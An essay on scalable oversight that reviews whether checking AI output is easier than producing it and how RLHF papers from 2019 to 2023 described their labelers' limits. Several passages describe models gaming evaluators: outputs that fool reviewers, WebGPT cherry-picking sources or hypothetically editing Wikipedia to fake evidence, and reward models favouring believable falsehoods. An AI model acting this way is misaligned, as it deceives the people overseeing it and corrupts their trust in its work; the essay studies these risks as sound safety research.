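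John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had objected to an earlier version of Leike's plan in a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that training an AI system to produce strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. He wrote that evaluation isn't easier than generation where this is the main problem. A reply in the discussion said it was very unclear how big the problem is for alignment research.

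Wentworth later challenged the comparison with NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample was that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell whether any given program will stop. Another participant noted that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the result may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

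Christiano replied that such cases need not be a problem when delegating work. If a client can't tell whether a program will stop, she can return it and ask for one that obviously does. In the example with primes, she could ask for the factors. He thought people believed the premise because of ordinary experience. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

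According to Wentworth, these examples work only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write them under that rule either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work. The chance needed depends on the rewards. In the library example, the overseer caught one copied essay in a thousand, and copying still earned more reward than honest work.

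Of their disagreements, the one about computer security comes closest to being testable. Christiano accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, because an attacker can concentrate on one place while a defender has to check everything. But he argued that a hole is usually quite easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that AI assistants could point it out. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same argument about bugs.

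Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm after hearing about it. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could recognize those tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice the hardest cases, so not having seen any proves little. He cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that people can hear a correct objection and fail to recognize it as correct. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone can confirm a flaw by attacking the system.

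This doesn't resolve a difficulty another participant raised, which is that confirming and fixing reported flaws one by one never shows that none remain. A developer needs that assurance before deploying a program where one flaw could be disastrous, and it depends on how thoroughly the assistants search. Christiano argued that the search should be good because, in his version of the plan, the same model does the work and helps to check it, so whatever it learns in one role should be available in the other. He researched cases where this fails because the model uses some knowledge to plan but not to answer questions.

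The two sides also tend to think of different properties. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a website like Instagram as an example of something that takes years to build but can be checked quickly. A visitor can soon see whether the pages load, but not whether the site stores passwords securely. In a later exchange, Wentworth's side of the argument was that people can safely delegate work with easy-to-verify properties, but that some properties that matter are not easy to verify.

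Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's coauthors in 2016, was more pessimistic. In June 2022 he argued that people can't tell from a highly capable system's output whether its consequences will be good, because the output takes effect in a world they only partly understand. He doubted that any plan could be both powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe and simple enough for people to check. Christiano disagreed and expected verification to be much easier than generation in most research, including alignment research.

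### How often people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh, Leike and colleagues measured how well people find flaws and how much an AI assistant helps. Labelers criticized short summaries that answered a question about a text. A model had written some of the summaries, and other labelers had written the rest, including some with a deliberate flaw that they had tried to make hard to detect. In half of the conditions, the labeler also saw eight criticisms written by a model.

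| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Criticisms of misleading summaries that the author accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |

The model's criticisms helped labelers find more flaws without noticeably lowering the share that were valid. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious. Even with assistance, labelers missed over half of the planted flaws.

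The experiment did not compare how hard it is to write a summary with how hard it is to judge one, so it doesn't test the evaluation premise directly. It does show that people could often hide a flaw from colleagues in the same pool. The task normally took no more than about ten minutes, but labelers had no time limit, and the instructions asked them to be careful enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90 percent of the time. Evaluation therefore took modest effort but was still unreliable when the author intended to mislead.

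Recursive reward modeling also requires that an assistant's work be easier to judge than the original work, which Saunders and colleagues call a key assumption. When labelers compared two criticisms, they agreed about 75 percent of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. This is only weak evidence against the assumption, because two criticisms of similar quality are hard to rank even for someone who understands both.

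Saunders and colleagues list as a limitation that evaluation is not always easier than generation. Someone judging a proposal for solving climate change may need help with complex economic questions. Judging the answers to those questions may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. Splitting the evaluation into smaller questions then leads back to the original one.

### How well models check answers

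Saunders and colleagues separately measured three abilities in language models. They had a model write two answers to a question and compared the quality of:

- **Generation:** an average answer
- **Discrimination:** the answer that the model itself rated less likely to contain a flaw
- **Critique:** the answer that came off better when the model criticized both and a person or a program judged the criticisms

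If a model is better at discrimination than generation, it can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. If it is also better at discrimination than critique, it can identify some weak answers without being able to explain what is wrong with them. The second gap matters for informed oversight because it suggests that the model has relevant information that doesn't reach the evaluator.

Discrimination and critique both beat generation consistently, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The comparison between discrimination and critique depended on the task:

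| Task | What a critique has to point out | Better at selecting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries on a topic | Any flaw | Discrimination |
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | A condition that the answer violates | Discrimination |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| Reading comprehension | A wrong answer and the right one | Critique |

On summaries, the advantage of discrimination over critique stayed about the same as models became larger. In 2022, Leike called the gap surprisingly small and said his team had since struggled to find clear examples of it in simple tasks or in code. He found this encouraging, but was worried that the gap didn't shrink as models grew. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have done well for unhelpful reasons, such as recognizing a careless labeler's writing style and marking down the summary without finding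 a flaw.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap more generally. One model, *f*, writes many answers, and a model *g* scores them. After removing the low-scoring answers, the researchers calculated

gap(*f*, *g*) = quality of the answers that remain − quality of all the answers

where *f* and *g* can be the same model. If 60 percent of a model's answers are correct and 70 percent of those it keeps are correct, the gap is 10 points. The researchers also used a relative version, which divides each question's gain by the greatest possible gain. In this example, filtering achieves a quarter of the possible improvement.

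In experiments by Song and colleagues, the premise held for some combinations of model and task and failed for others. On two sets of mathematics problems, they sampled 128 answers per question from each of several model families. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained nothing from nearly every method of checking their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems. With certain methods, such as asking a model to explain its verdict and then give a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining computation. Most models gained nothing on tasks that required retrieving information, or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities.

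Song and colleagues also had one model write answers and a different one check them. The gap increased with the checker's ability and decreased with the writer's. When a model trained repeatedly on answers it had selected itself, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, and its answers became less varied. Recursive reward modeling needs evaluators to improve at least as quickly as the agents they judge, and these results suggest that evaluators won't do so automatically.

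*Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar pattern on three kinds of problems. Checking helped most when the answers came from models of weak to medium strength. It sometimes brought a weaker model close to a stronger one, but for some pairs it widened the gap.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that researchers use the same name for different gaps between producing and evaluating. A computational gap arises when a solution is slow to find but quick to check, as with a round trip through 20 towns. An aesthetic gap, which nobody can measure objectively, arises when someone recognizes great prose but can't write it. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it. Evidence that checking arithmetic is easier than doing it therefore doesn't show that judging a novel is easier than writing one.

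To study the gap between recognizing a fact and stating it, the researchers taught small open models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could recognize a new fact before they could state it, and recognition survived later training on other subjects better than recall did. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

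Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. It stated the correct score 50 percent of the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts are right 84 percent of the time if correct and incorrect scores are equally common. However, guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a basketball score. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a checker would get by always giving the same verdict, which leaves 34 points out of a possible 50.

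A checker's usefulness also depends on how many of the answers it checks are wrong. Suppose only 10 of 100 proposed scores are correct. At the same rates, GPT-5.4 would accept 8 of those and about 11 of the 90 incorrect ones, so more than half of the scores it approved would be wrong. The kind of wrong answer matters too, because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than it can reject "London".

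Such an effect appeared when models judged whether a song held a certain position on a music chart in a certain week. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position the week before or after. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve their overall accuracy at checking. Developers might prefer smaller versions of the models as evaluators because they cost less to run, but these versions lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones.

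## How language-model papers of 2019 to 2022 described their labelers

Someone judging a summary or an essay usually has no answer key, unlike researchers scoring a model that checks basketball results. From 2019 to 2022, six papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind applied the 2017 training loop to language models, with labelers comparing summaries, answers and conversations instead of video clips. The OpenAI papers in particular describe in detail how the company chose its labelers, what it asked them to judge, and what worried the researchers about the results.

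### Copied summaries in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one cheerfully and the other with vivid description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

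OpenAI obtained the labels through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and sent it written instructions and about 100 comparisons that OpenAI's researchers had judged. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into the freelancers' work and dropped those who did badly. Because freelancers were checked against the trusted labelers' answers, this screening could catch carelessness but not a mistake that the trusted labelers shared.

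Labelers were instructed to look for summaries that were useful, accurate, and made sense on their own, and to penalize information that wasn't in the text. The instructions did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences, which beat the trained model on 55 percent of posts and 60 percent of articles.

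Copying did make the summaries more truthful. The researchers read 30 summaries from each dataset and counted those that made only statements supported by the source:

| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on labelers' choices | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Labelers had therefore penalized inaccuracy, but accuracy didn't explain why they ranked copied sentences above human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labelers had judged the summaries by a different standard from the one the researchers intended. The researchers suspected that some labelers did little more than check whether sentences appeared in the article, which is quick to do.

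This shortcut works well on ordinary summaries, where copied text is usually true, but it causes systematic errors once training has produced a model that only copies. The researchers partly blamed their own setup, in which labels arrived continuously while the model trained. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels.

They also called it "perilous" to test a model using the same pool of people whose judgments trained it. A high score then shows that the model has learned what those people choose, which may include their mistakes. The 96 percent preference for copied summaries is an example.

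Honest labelers also had trouble choosing among four flawed summaries, because they had to decide, for example, whether a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence. Two of the researchers picked the same Reddit summary only 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that averaging more labels would solve this, and suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still accept that each has found a real one. OpenAI collected descriptions of this kind for its 2022 work on model-written criticisms.

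In one incident, the labelers judged correctly, but training still went wrong because a coding error had reversed the reward. The error left intact the part of the training that kept the text natural. Labelers gave very low ratings to sexually explicit text, as instructed, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop the process, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt the assembly line.

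### Closer supervision in 2020

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with larger models and a different way of managing labelers. They collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them. They hired people through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. The process had four parts:

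1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labelers, and then wrote the instructions.
2. New labelers took paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
3. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale.
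4. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare people. They answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

The third part helped labelers notice more, because ambiguities in a summary are easier to spot before reading the story. A reader who already knows the story fills in the gaps without realizing it.

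On one set of comparisons in 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because labelers now chose between two summaries and would agree half the time by guessing. Adjusted for chance, so that guessing scores 0 and full agreement scores 100 percent, labeler-researcher agreement on Reddit summaries rose from 17 percent in 2019 to 54 percent in 2020, while agreement among researchers stayed about the same, at 48 and 46 percent. (The 2019 labeler-researcher figure is based on the 38 percent in that paper's appendix. The main text gives 46 percent, which the appendix reports as agreement between labelers.) Labelers had become much better substitutes for the researchers, although the size of the improvement is approximate because the two projects compared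 different summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues use "labeler accuracy" to mean agreement with the researchers. This fits their goal of producing summaries that are good "according to our judgments". It is also reasonable for much of the task, since no fact determines how many details a short summary should include. But some errors are factual. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she was having doubts about trying on dresses, which she never wrote. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four of seven labelers chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this example to show how accuracy can conflict with coverage, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a majority of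 labelers can prefer a summary that contains a false statement.

Another test came closer to having known right answers. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared the edited versions with the originals. These people preferred the edited version 84.1 percent of the time overall, but only 76.4 percent of the time when the edit made the summary shorter. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time overall and 62.6 percent of the time when it was shorter. If the edits were in fact improvements, people underrated short summaries somewhat and the reward model underrated them more.

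In the 2020 project, labelers again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. This surprised the researchers, who examined 143 judgments and found 20 in which labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its author expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article. The information may have been true, but labelers reasonably treated it as invented because they had only the article. The researchers generally agreed with the labelers' ratings, so for news, poor human-written summaries probably explain part of the 2019 result.

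For Reddit posts, labelers in 2019 preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97 percent of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly. Between the two studies, the researchers had removed many weak posts and summaries, so better supervision may not explain the whole reversal.

The limitations paragraph in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* discusses the time needed to collect the labels, which took thousands of hours of labelers' work and a great deal of the researchers' own time. The researchers discuss what labelers can judge under future directions, where they hope to extend the method to tasks "where humans can't easily evaluate the quality of model outputs" and suggest training AI systems to help. Elsewhere they write that the method suits tasks for which "it is feasible for humans to evaluate" outputs. They expected mistakes to become harder to spot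 as systems improved, but pointed out that anyone can catch an inaccurate news summary by reading the article. A year later, OpenAI's book-summarization project took on a task whose outputs are harder for humans to evaluate.

### Citations in place of research

A labeler judging an answer to an open question has no article to check it against. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to supply sources by training GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations from the pages it visited, and write a paragraph-length answer that cites them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

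The researchers hired 10 freelancers from Upwork, who supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 contractors from the labeling company Surge AI, who supplied the rest. Five people produced about half of the data. Most labelers had at least an undergraduate degree, and all had passed a paid trial in which the researchers checked their work by hand. Each comparison took about 10 minutes, whereas judging a pair of video clips in the 2017 experiments had taken a few seconds.

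Even so, labelers judged only whether each claim was supported, meaning that it was common knowledge or backed by a reliable reference. The researchers did not require them to find out whether an answer was true, because this "would have been difficult and subjective". The full procedure asked labelers to rate the trustworthiness of the sources, mark the support for each claim, compare the answers on several criteria, and then give an overall rating. Training used only the overall rating, and for most of the project the other steps were optional in 90 percent of comparisons.

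Judging whether sources support an answer is easier than judging whether the answer is true, and labelers can follow clearer rules for it. But the model chooses the sources. Suppose someone asks whether a certain herb improves sleep, and of ten studies, nine found no effect and one small study found a benefit. An answer that quotes only the small study can have a reliable source for every claim, so a labeler who follows the instructions will mark it as well supported. She can't see the problem unless she knows about the other nine studies. The model may have found them while browsing, and would then have information about its own answer that she lacks.

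Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, and expected it to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They also gave an example of the model relying on an unreliable source. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They proposed debate as a remedy for cherry-picking, with models looking for evidence on both sides.

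A model with more freedom could also create its own evidence. The researchers pointed out that if WebGPT had been able to fill in online forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference. Reinforcement learning would probably have rewarded this if the model ever tried it. The researchers considered the risk very low because WebGPT could only run searches and follow existing links.

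Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT invented fewer plausible falsehoods than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because "it was challenging for labelers to spot subtle hallucinations". They also worried that citations make answers look more authoritative, so users may rely on the answers too much.

The WebGPT paper tested truthfulness separately with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The best version of WebGPT answered truthfully 75 percent of the time, and its answers were both true and informative 54 percent of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. On questions from the Reddit forum, labelers preferred the same model's answers to human-written ones 56 percent of the time. The two sets of questions are very different, so a model can win most comparisons against people on one and still answer a quarter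 of the other falsely.

### InstructGPT and whose preferences count

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. They trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT, mainly on requests that OpenAI's customers had typed into an earlier InstructGPT model. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale ranked four to nine outputs for each request.

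The researchers looked for people who would notice harmful or offensive text and who were attentive to the preferences of different groups. Their screening test measured whether candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, ranked outputs as the researchers did, and wrote good responses to sensitive requests. Once hired, labelers received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a chat room.

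Labelers who had passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. The researchers also hired a second group, who had not taken the test and whose judgments they did not use for training. That group agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, so screening apparently didn't raise agreement. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 people, though it could still have learned quirks that both groups shared.

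Ouyang and colleagues mention in a footnote that they generally told labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Like the "can't tell" button of 2017, this instruction works only if labelers realize what they don't know. The researchers also asked labelers at first to mark outputs that were "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content.

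When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the researchers put helpfulness first during training. In the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Choosing otherwise during training would have required difficult decisions that they left for later work.

InstructGPT's labelers may have caused a systematic error by following their instructions. The researchers had told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model learned to hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result because too many factors were involved. The researchers suspected that labelers had rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model had learned this preference.

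The InstructGPT paper also touches on informed oversight when it explains how the researchers measured honesty. Honesty means saying what you believe, but they could not find out what the model believed because it is "a big black box", so they measured whether its statements were true. On tasks such as summarization, where the customer's text contains all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. Labelers made these judgments too, but they could check each answer against the text. On TruthfulQA, most versions of InstructGPT did better than GPT-3, though the smallest did slightly worse.

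In their limitations section, Ouyang and colleagues mainly discuss whose preferences the model learns. They write that labelers' identities, beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may affect their value judgments, and that the group is "clearly not representative" of everyone the models will affect. To save money, they usually had only one person label each comparison, so they could miss disagreements. They also thought that when labelers disagree, following the average labeler might be wrong. For text that particularly affects a minority group, for example, they might want to give more weight to labelers from that group. In a separate section, "Who are we aligning to?", they add that the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who sent the requests also shaped what the model learned.

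The limitations section does not discuss whether labelers can tell a true answer from a false one. It acknowledges that the models still make up facts but doesn't connect this to the people who ranked the outputs. A discussion of future research mentions that books are hard for people to evaluate directly. The researchers also concede that by working on current systems they are "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". This makes poor judgment by labelers sound like a future problem, even though the footnote about expertise shows that some requests already exceeded the labelers' expertise.

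Recruiting labelers who represented the public would not have ensured that they could detect falsehoods, or vice versa. If OpenAI had recruited a perfectly representative panel of 10,000 people, all of them might still have believed the same well-written falsehood. A panel of experts would have caught more falsehoods but represented the public less well.

### Weekly updates and search results

In Anthropic's first large project of this kind, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and assistants about once a week with new human judgments. This schedule resembles the compromise that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended after their trouble with continuous labeling. New labels can correct errors in the reward model, but they don't correct errors in the labelers' own judgment.

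*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes how the company collected these judgments. Crowdworkers saw two responses to a prompt and chose the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. Anthropic collected the two kinds of data separately, so workers did not have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. For the harmlessness data, workers also wrote prompts intended to provoke harmful responses, a practice called red teaming. In either task, a falsehood makes a response less likely to be chosen only if the worker notices it.

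*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that, like WebGPT, used evidence from the web. Sparrow writes a search query, and the software adds a page title and a fragment of text from Google's results to the conversation before Sparrow replies. The interface can show people the same search results as supporting evidence. Sparrow has less control over the evidence than WebGPT had because it doesn't select the quotation, but it can still influence the results through its wording of the query. A search for the benefits of a herb, for example, is likely to return more favorable pages than a search for clinical trials of it.

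### Comparing the OpenAI papers

The four OpenAI papers share a method and several authors, which makes them the easiest to compare:

| Paper | Labelers | Agreement rate | Check against truth | Kind of caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Freelancers hired through Scale AI | Reddit summaries, choosing among four: labelers with each other 46%, researchers with each other 61% | Researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset for accuracy | Labelers did not evaluate the quality the researchers wanted |
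| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, trained by the researchers | Choosing between two: labelers with researchers 77%, researchers with each other 73%, labelers with each other 72% | Researchers reviewed a sample of surprising preferences | The method suits tasks that people can evaluate; harder tasks need other methods |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | 56 contractors from Upwork and Surge AI | Choosing between two: labelers with researchers 74%, labelers with each other 73% | TruthfulQA | Models can select convincing references, and labelers miss subtle errors |
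| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale | Ranking four to nine outputs: screened labelers 72.6%, unscreened labelers 77.3% | TruthfulQA; invented facts on tasks with a source text | Labelers don't represent everyone affected; a footnote covers missing expertise |

Most of the checks in the table's fourth column measure how often the model was right, not how often labelers chose the right output. The 2020 review examined labelers' own choices, but it used a small sample and relied on the researchers' judgment. Agreement rates were therefore the main published evidence about the labelers.

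### Why agreement is not accuracy

After the first project, most of the agreement rates in the table are close to 73 percent. What this implies about accuracy depends on whether labelers make the same mistakes. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and two labelers are each right with probability *p*. (In reality, many comparisons are close calls without a clear answer.) If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

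*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73

The equation has two solutions, *p* = 0.84 and *p* = 0.16. At *p* = 0.84, both labelers are right 70.6 percent of the time and both are wrong 2.6 percent of the time, so they agree about 73 percent of the time. Two labelers who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right, so choosing 0.84 assumes that the labelers are competent.

Now suppose that both labelers are always wrong on the same 20 percent of items, perhaps because the false answers there cite convincing sources. They always agree on those items. To reach 73 percent overall, they need to agree on a fraction *a* of the rest:

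0.20 + 0.80 × *a* = 0.73, so *a* = 0.6625

If their errors on these remaining items are independent, each labeler is right on about 78.5 percent of them, by the same method as before. Since neither is ever right on the first 20 percent, overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.785 = 0.63

Agreement of 73 percent can therefore mean 84 or 63 percent accuracy. Adding labelers widens the gap. A majority of three is right 93 percent of the time if errors are independent, but only 70 percent of the time with the shared blind spot, and in that case no number of labelers can bring accuracy above 80 percent.

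Stiennon and colleagues combined labels by taking the most common choice of three labelers. On the items they tested, this choice agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for individual labelers. The expected result is about 78 percent if labelers and researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, and about 76 percent if they all share a blind spot covering 20 percent of items. The measured figure is too close to both to show whether the errors were mostly independent.

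When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. They may have corrected each other's mistakes, or the more persuasive person may have won, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean their judgments were more accurate.

Items with known answers can reveal a blind spot that labelers share, because researchers can count how often all the labelers get them wrong. OpenAI's 2022 work on model-written criticisms had labelers plant flaws in summaries, which allows this kind of check.

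Agreement becomes even less informative as training continues. Suppose the model learns to exploit the blind spot, which then covers half of all comparisons instead of a fifth. If the labelers judge the other half as well as before, their agreement rises from 73 to 83 percent while their accuracy falls from 63 to 39 percent. A team that monitored only agreement would think its labelers were improving.

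## Where the caveat was kept, narrowed or dropped after 2022

Since labelers can agree more while judging worse, readers depend on researchers and developers to state what their evaluators could judge. Silence alone doesn't show that someone dropped the caveat, because some tasks don't need it. A document drops the caveat if it meets all of these conditions:

- It relies on people's judgments of outputs.
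- It claims success beyond what those people could check.
- It neither states this limit nor measures it.

A paper on training a model to write limericks can omit the caveat because anyone can tell whether a limerick works. If the paper also claimed that feedback from the same labelers had improved the model's medical advice, it would need to describe what they knew about medicine or include a review of the answers by doctors.

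### The ChatGPT announcement

OpenAI (2022) kept the caveat in its product announcement for ChatGPT that November. It had trained ChatGPT using InstructGPT's methods with small changes. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies from the model.

The first limitation OpenAI lists for ChatGPT is that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". One reason OpenAI gives is that "during RL training, there's currently no source of truth". The reward came from a model of the trainers' rankings, so a false answer that trainers believed could score as well as a true one.

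OpenAI also explains that imitating people can mislead a model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not what the demonstrator knows. Suppose a trainer looks up the date of an obscure treaty and includes it in her reply. A model that doesn't know the date may learn to state exact dates whether or not it knows them. If she instead writes that she doesn't know, a model that does know may learn to withhold the answer. Christiano's 2016 problem concerned the same difference in knowledge, but in settings where people rate a model's answers instead of demonstrating their own.

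In the announcement, OpenAI also attributes ChatGPT's wordiness partly to a systematic error by trainers, who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". OpenAI still credits human feedback with substantially reducing untruthful outputs. Both statements can be true if trainers catch many falsehoods and miss others, but OpenAI gives no figures for how many they miss.

Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) quoted OpenAI's sentence about plausible wrong answers but explained them differently, saying that ChatGPT doesn't actually "know" anything and so has no yardstick for accuracy. OpenAI's explanation assumed that the model does know things, including some that its trainers don't.

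### Llama 2 and judging beyond one's own writing

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly available language models, comes closer to dropping the caveat. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and recorded how much better their choice was.

Under the heading "Beyond Human Supervision", the report explains why Meta came to prefer reinforcement learning to training on answers written by people. A model that imitates annotators can write no better than the most skilled of them. With reinforcement learning, it may find answers that none of them would have written, and people can still compare answers that are "beyond their own writing competencies". In support, the report argues that people who aren't accomplished artists can still appreciate and critique art.

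This is the evaluation premise without the exceptions that Leike and colleagues attached to it in 2018. The comparison with art works for a poem or a wedding toast, but an annotator can admire an answer about whether two drugs are safe to take together without knowing whether it is true. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the claim that annotators can judge outputs that are better than those they could create, and lists it as an advantage of RLHF.

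Meta's evaluation supports a narrower claim. Three raters judged each response to about 4,000 prompts, and the largest Llama 2 chat model beat ChatGPT on 36 percent of them and tied on 31.5 percent. Meta warns that the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, where raters would probably have had the most trouble. It also calls human evaluation "inherently subjective and noisy". This caveat covers random error, but Meta's list of limitations doesn't mention mistakes that all the raters might share.

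Fine-tuning raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 50 to 64 percent, while ChatGPT scored 78 percent. The benchmark measures the model's errors, but not whether annotators would have noticed them.

Another passage comes close to the informed oversight problem. Meta built its reward model from a version of the chat model so that the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows. Meta explains that a difference in information could otherwise lead the reward model to favor invented facts. But the reward model is trained to predict annotators' choices. If annotators regularly prefer well-written falsehoods, it predicts their choices best by giving those falsehoods high scores, even when it has the information to recognize them as false. The reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge* can fail in the same way, by learning to give the answer a person would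 reach.

The report nevertheless says that the reward model's ranking task "has no ambiguity", so improving the reward model directly improves the chat model, all else being equal. That conclusion follows only if the annotators' choices are right. Meta checked whether its reward model was drifting from human preferences by comparing it with a second one trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence. The comparison could reveal a peculiarity of Meta's annotators, but not a false belief they shared with the people who labeled the public data.

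"Beyond Human Supervision" drops the caveat, because it extends the claim to any writing better than the annotators' own and supports it with an analogy. Meta does not drop the caveat in the evaluation results, where it says which kinds of prompts it left out.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, simplified the training itself. Their method, DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the usual RLHF goal, in which a language model π should earn a high reward *r* without moving too far from its starting version π₀:

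maximize E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model back. The best solution makes the probability of an answer *y* proportional to π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β), the same form as in Taylor's proposal for informed oversight. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward:

*r*(*y*) = β · log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers. The resulting formula for the labeler's choice contains only the language model's own probabilities before and after training, so a developer can adjust the model directly until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

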